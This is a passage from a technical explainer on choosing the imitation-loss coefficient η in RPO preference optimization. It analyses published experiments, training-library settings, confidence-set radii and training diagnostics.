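| 10 | 10.1 | 90 | 1,000 |

If the data cover the target poorly, a smaller η than the theorem prescribes gives a better bound. A larger η gives better protection against falling below the baseline, because that protection depends only on the slack. A developer who mainly wants to avoid making the model worse should therefore err towards a large η, while one who hopes to match a distant target should err towards a small one.

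A wrong guess about the reward range can produce values far outside this table. The published values of η for ranges of 1 and 5 differ by a factor of about 1,600. Using one value where the other applies raises the 2 at C = 1 to about 1,600.

However, choosing η by trial and error does not invalidate the theorem. The random event in its proof is that every reward function in the class has roughly the likelihood it should have, which does not depend on η. The bound therefore holds for all values of η at once, including one a developer chose after seeing the results. Tuning η determines s, which sets the size of the bound. Tuning ζ for a confidence set is riskier, because a value that is too small can exclude r*.

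### How Liu and colleagues chose 0.005

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two pairs of models. Each pair has an RPO model and a DPO model trained with the same β, batch size and learning rate. The Zephyr-beta models start from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and train on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. The Zephyr-gemma models start from a fine-tuned Gemma-7B and train on a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons.

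They report η = 0.005 for both RPO models. The main text gives evaluation performance on the test split as the criterion, while the appendix gives validation loss on that split. They used separate prompts from the split for the final evaluation.

If 0.005 is the theorem's η, the weight on the imitation loss is ηβ, which is 0.00005 for the beta pair (β = 0.01) and 0.00025 for the gemma pair (β = 0.05). If 0.005 is instead the weight that the code applies to the imitation loss, η is 0.5 for the beta pair and 0.1 for the gemma pair. The paper's wording supports the first reading but doesn't confirm that the code used 0.005 that way.

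The size of the gradients gives some evidence for the second reading, in which the weight is 0.005. At the start of training, DPO pushes up the log-probability of a chosen response with weight β/2. The imitation term adds 1% to that push under the first reading, compared with 100% for the beta pair and 20% for the gemma pair under the second. Liu and colleagues observed notably higher log-probabilities for chosen responses with RPO than with DPO, which is easier to explain under the second reading. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two halves of the DPO gradient partly cancel and the DPO push weakens during training, so a small imitation term can have a larger effect than its weight suggests.

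The two readings lead to very different bounds. For the beta pair, with log(M/δ) = 100, the slack is 1.0 in reward units at η = 0.005 and 0.01 at η = 0.5. With κ and a reward range of 3, the part of the bound that comes from underestimating a target with C = 1 is 0.31 at η = 0.005 and 31 at η = 0.5.

For the same reward class, the formula gives an η about 2.9 times as large for a dataset of 7,000 as for one of 60,000. Neither reading matches this, because the first keeps η constant and the second makes it one-fifth as large on the smaller dataset.

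### What the experiments found

GPT-4 compared answers to held-out prompts. After discarding annotations that did not follow the instructions, Liu and colleagues had 150 examples for each pair. RPO won 56% against DPO in the beta pair and 54% in the gemma pair. The standard error is about 4 points, so these results are 1.5 and 1 standard errors above an even split. Distinguishing a true rate of 54% from an even split at two standard errors would take about 625 examples.

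Two public benchmarks give more data. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a version of GPT-4 prefers the model's answers to its own, with and without an adjustment for length.

| Model | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted (%) | AlpacaEval, unadjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, beta | 5.088 | 7.19 | 4.69 |
| DPO, beta | 7.278 | 21.15 | 17.27 |
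| RPO, beta | 7.381 | 23.28 | 21.01 |
| Released Zephyr-beta | 7.200 | 13.20 | 10.99 |
| Reference, gemma | 7.266 | 8.35 | 4.61 |
| DPO, gemma | 7.688 | 15.36 | 13.69 |
| RPO, gemma | 7.916 | 15.51 | 13.85 |
| Released Zephyr-gemma | 7.719 | 14.78 | 12.14 |

RPO beats DPO in all six comparisons. Its length-adjusted AlpacaEval gain is about 2 points for the beta pair and 0.15 for the gemma pair. In the beta series, the paper's own DPO run beats the officially released DPO model by 8 points, so ordinary differences between training runs can evidently matter more than the imitation term. Each result comes from a single random seed. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, RPO won 57.8% on MT-Bench for the beta pair and 52.0% on AlpacaEval for the gemma pair.

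A further experiment on the gemma series divides the imitation loss by the number of tokens in the chosen response and weights it by 0.2, with β = 0.5. RPO solves 49.9% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, against 45.3% for DPO. It scores 3.4 points higher than DPO on the easy part of the ARC science questions and 0.2 points lower on the hard part. The two tie on the MBPP programming problems, and RPO is 2.4 points ahead on the extended version.

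These results suggest that the imitation term helps slightly, or at least does little harm. They don't test the theorem's formula, because Liu and colleagues chose the coefficient empirically and report no results for other values.

### The imitation weight in training libraries

The weight of 0.2 in the last experiment multiplies the imitation loss directly. The model card for its DPO baseline, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-gemma-dpo-avg*, likewise lists an "SFT loss coefficient" (supervised fine-tuning) of 0. To recover η, one has to divide such a coefficient by β and account for the averaging over tokens.

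Averaging the loss over tokens makes η depend on the length of each comparison's chosen answer. For a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.2 on the token-averaged loss is a weight of 0.001 on the log-probability of the whole answer. With β = 0.5, this means η = 0.002. For a 20-token answer, the same setting means η = 0.02. The theorem doesn't cover an η that varies between comparisons.

The documentation of Swift, a library for fine-tuning language models, presents the term as a practical aid. It describes a parameter called `rpo_alpha` that mixes in some imitation loss to make training more stable. It also recommends fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO, which moves the reference model closer to the data. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also identifies unstable training as a weakness of DPO and proposes a "budget-controlled" form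 of regularization.

An example in TRL's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation page of another widely used library, combines three losses. The weights are 0.8 for the DPO loss, 0.2 for a second preference loss and 1.0 for the imitation loss. Suppose β is 0.1 and we count the two preference losses as one. If the imitation loss sums over tokens, the implied η is 10. If it averages over a 200-token answer, the implied η is 0.05. Without knowing which convention applies, we can't determine η to within a factor of 200.

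*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) also goes by RPO and also has a parameter η, but its η multiplies the difference between two responses' rewards instead of weighting an imitation loss. A value of η from one method is therefore no guide to choosing η in the other.

### Choosing among trained policies

Tuning can do more than pick an arbitrary s. Suppose a developer trains K policies with different values of η, has people compare m answers from each with answers from a common opponent, and keeps the policy with the highest observed win rate. If the comparisons are new and independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen policy's true win rate is within

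2·√( log(2K/δ)/(2m) )

of the best of the K. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent results strays from its expectation. C, κ and the covering number play no role.

Because K enters only through a logarithm, a wide search is only slightly worse than a narrow one. Eight values of η, each three times the last, cover the range from 0.000009 to 0.0145. If the best value lies in that range, one of the eight is within a factor of √3 of it, and the main term of the resulting policy's bound is at most 15% above 2C. At C = 10, that term is at most about 23, compared with 101 for the prescribed η. A good search can therefore recover most of what the likelihood penalty loses when C is unknown.

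This requires many labels, though. For eight policies and δ = 0.05, getting within 5 percentage points of the best win rate takes about 4,600 comparisons per policy, or 37,000 in all, which is more than half the size of UltraFeedback. Collecting them also abandons the premise of offline training that no further judgements are available. A developer who can collect that many labels might do better to train on some of them.

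Selection by win rate can also favor a policy with lower expected reward. Suppose the opponent's answers all have reward 1. A policy whose answers have reward 3 half the time and 0 otherwise has an expected reward of 1.5 and wins 57.5% of comparisons. A policy whose answers always have reward 1.4 wins 59.9%, so it would be selected. This is fine if win rate is the goal, but a result about win rates does not carry over directly to the bounds on J.

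Validation loss is easier to measure but doesn't give this assurance. Held-out comparisons from the old data test whether a policy ranks familiar responses correctly. In the earlier example where a beat b and c never appeared, the held-out DPO loss would be the same however often the policy returned c. Choosing η by validation loss can therefore miss the errors that pessimism is meant to prevent. If the loss includes the imitation term, it also isn't directly comparable across values of η, because each value weights that term differently.

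A learned reward model or an AI judge can at least score the policies' own answers, but scoring more answers reduces only the random part of the error. If the judge's win rates can be off by up to 5 points for each policy, the selected policy can be up to 10 points worse than the best candidate, however large m is. A search over many settings will also favour policies that the judge overrates, so overoptimization recurs in the choice of hyperparameters.

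Length is a known source of such errors. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, RPO beats DPO on AlpacaEval for the beta pair by 3.7 points without the length adjustment and by 2.1 with it. The adjusted figure is probably closer to human preferences, but the adjustment removes only length bias.

When the budget for new labels is small, testing one finished policy against the baseline makes more sense than tuning the coefficient. With 1,000 new comparisons, an observed win rate of 54% is enough to conclude at the 95% level that the policy wins more than half the time. This replaces an uncomputable guarantee with a measured one, although it doesn't show whether training may have missed better policies.

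### Radii that need fewer constants

One can also remove the unknown constants from the algorithm. Splitting the data removes the covering number from the confidence set. The algorithm fits a reward function r̂ to one half of the comparisons, then keeps every function whose total log-likelihood on the other half is within log(1/δ) of r̂'s.

This set contains r* with probability at least 1 − δ, by the same likelihood-ratio argument as in FREEHAND's proof. That proof has to cover all M functions at once because FREEHAND fits r̂ to the same data. Here r̂ doesn't depend on the held-out labels, so the argument only has to cover one function, and the radius is log 20 ≈ 3 for δ = 0.05, whatever the reward class. Statisticians call this technique universal inference.

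The set is valid even if r̂ fits poorly, though it is then larger. One can also check whether a reward function belongs to the set by computing that function's held-out loss, without knowing the lowest loss any network could reach. For six linear features, the set extends on average to about 9 below the best fit to the held-out half, instead of the 100 in the calculation above. The covering number still affects how much the set shrinks as data accumulate, but the method can be run without knowing its value. The inner minimization is as hard as before.

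A different approach derives the radius from how often people compared each response. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) treats the responses to a prompt as points in a network, with the number of comparisons as the strength of each link. It subtracts a penalty from each response's estimated reward, with larger penalties for weakly connected responses. A closed-form formula then turns an existing DPO policy into the pessimistic one without retraining.

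Their penalty is √ρ times a factor that depends only on the counts. For A responses and rewards between −B and B, ρ equals an unspecified constant times κ²·(A + log(1/δ)), where κ is the slope constant for a range of 2B. The counts are known, but the reward bound B is as hard to determine as before. With three responses, rewards between −1.5 and 1.5, δ = 0.05 and that constant set to 1, √ρ is about 54.

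Their estimates also make the guarantee for one response depend on how well the data cover the others, because they fix the unknown constant in the rewards by making the rewards for each prompt sum to zero. Suppose people compare a with b 100 times and b with c once. The count factors are about 0.34 for a, 0.34 for b and 0.67 for c. Even with a million comparisons of a with b, the factor for a would still be 0.33, because a is measured against an average that includes the uncertain reward for c. If a were measured against b instead, its factor would be 0.1 after 100 comparisons and would keep shrinking with more. Subtracting a baseline policy avoids this dependence on c.

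In a simulated grid world, the method earns a return of 0.609 against 0.570 for DPO, with 73% fewer constraint violations. The test on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model replaces the penalty with an ambiguity score and a strength that Ahmed and colleagues set to 1 or 3, so it does not use the radius. Accuracy in predicting preferences stays at 0.58 in both cases, with a 95% interval from about 0.48 to 0.67. The reweighting therefore did no visible harm, but the test does not show whether the radius is the right size.

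The constants are less of a problem for linear rewards and numerical ratings. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) studies a family of confidence sets with different shapes, each with a width of d^(1/p)·√(8·log(d/δ)/n), where d is the number of features, n the number of ratings and p the choice of norm. The formula assumes that the scale of the noise in the ratings is known.

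With p = 2, the set is the ellipsoid that Xie and colleagues' method reduces to for such problems. For 100 features, 60,000 ratings and δ = 0.05, the ellipsoid has a width of 0.32. With p = ∞, the set is a box with a width of 0.032. Each bound is the set's width times a measure of the target's coverage, which is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates for the box and the Euclidean length for the ellipsoid. The box's bound is ten times smaller if the target depends on a single coordinate, and the two bounds are the same if it depends equally on all 100.

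Li and colleagues prove that the box is optimal up to logarithmic factors for a range of coverage conditions at once, while the ellipsoid is not. A developer using the box therefore doesn't have to know which condition holds, but still has to set the width from a formula. With comparisons instead of ratings, that formula would also depend on the slope constant, and therefore on the reward range.

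### Warning signs during training

Developers can monitor several quantities without new labels. The most common is the log-probability of chosen responses. DPO often lowers it during training, and Liu and colleagues interpret the decline as a consequence of overoptimization, in which probability moves to responses that the data cover less well.

The earlier example with two reward functions shows why this sign is ambiguous. RPO moved most of the probability from s to the unseen response v, and the learned policy got a reward of only 0.16 because r₁ was the true reward. If r₂ were the true reward, the same policy would get 0.82. The probability of s falls by the same amount in both cases, so the drop shows that probability has moved to uncovered responses but not whether the move helped.

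The sign becomes less useful once the training loss includes an imitation term, since that term directly raises the log-probability of chosen responses. A higher log-probability under RPO partly reflects successful optimization of that term, and the policy may still have shifted its remaining probability toward bad responses.

A large KL divergence from the reference model also shows that the policy has moved, but as the last section explained, it does not measure how well the data cover the policy's new responses. The divergence can be high for a policy that always returns one well-covered answer, and low for a policy that gives a little probability to a very rare, very bad answer.

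The spread of implied rewards, β·log(π/π_ref), is a useful check on the constants. If a developer calculated η for a range of 3 but the implied gaps on training pairs reach 8, the slope constant is about 3,000 instead of 22, and the calculation no longer applies. Small gaps on training pairs are less informative, because the implied rewards of responses outside the data can be arbitrarily low or high.

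Finally, one can retrain with η three times larger and three times smaller. If the resulting policies behave very differently, the unknown constants matter and choosing η requires fresh labels. But the policies can agree for harmless or harmful reasons. In the original three-response example, every positive η correctly rules out the unseen response c. In the example with two reward functions, the minimax swap causes the failure, so no value of η can repair it.
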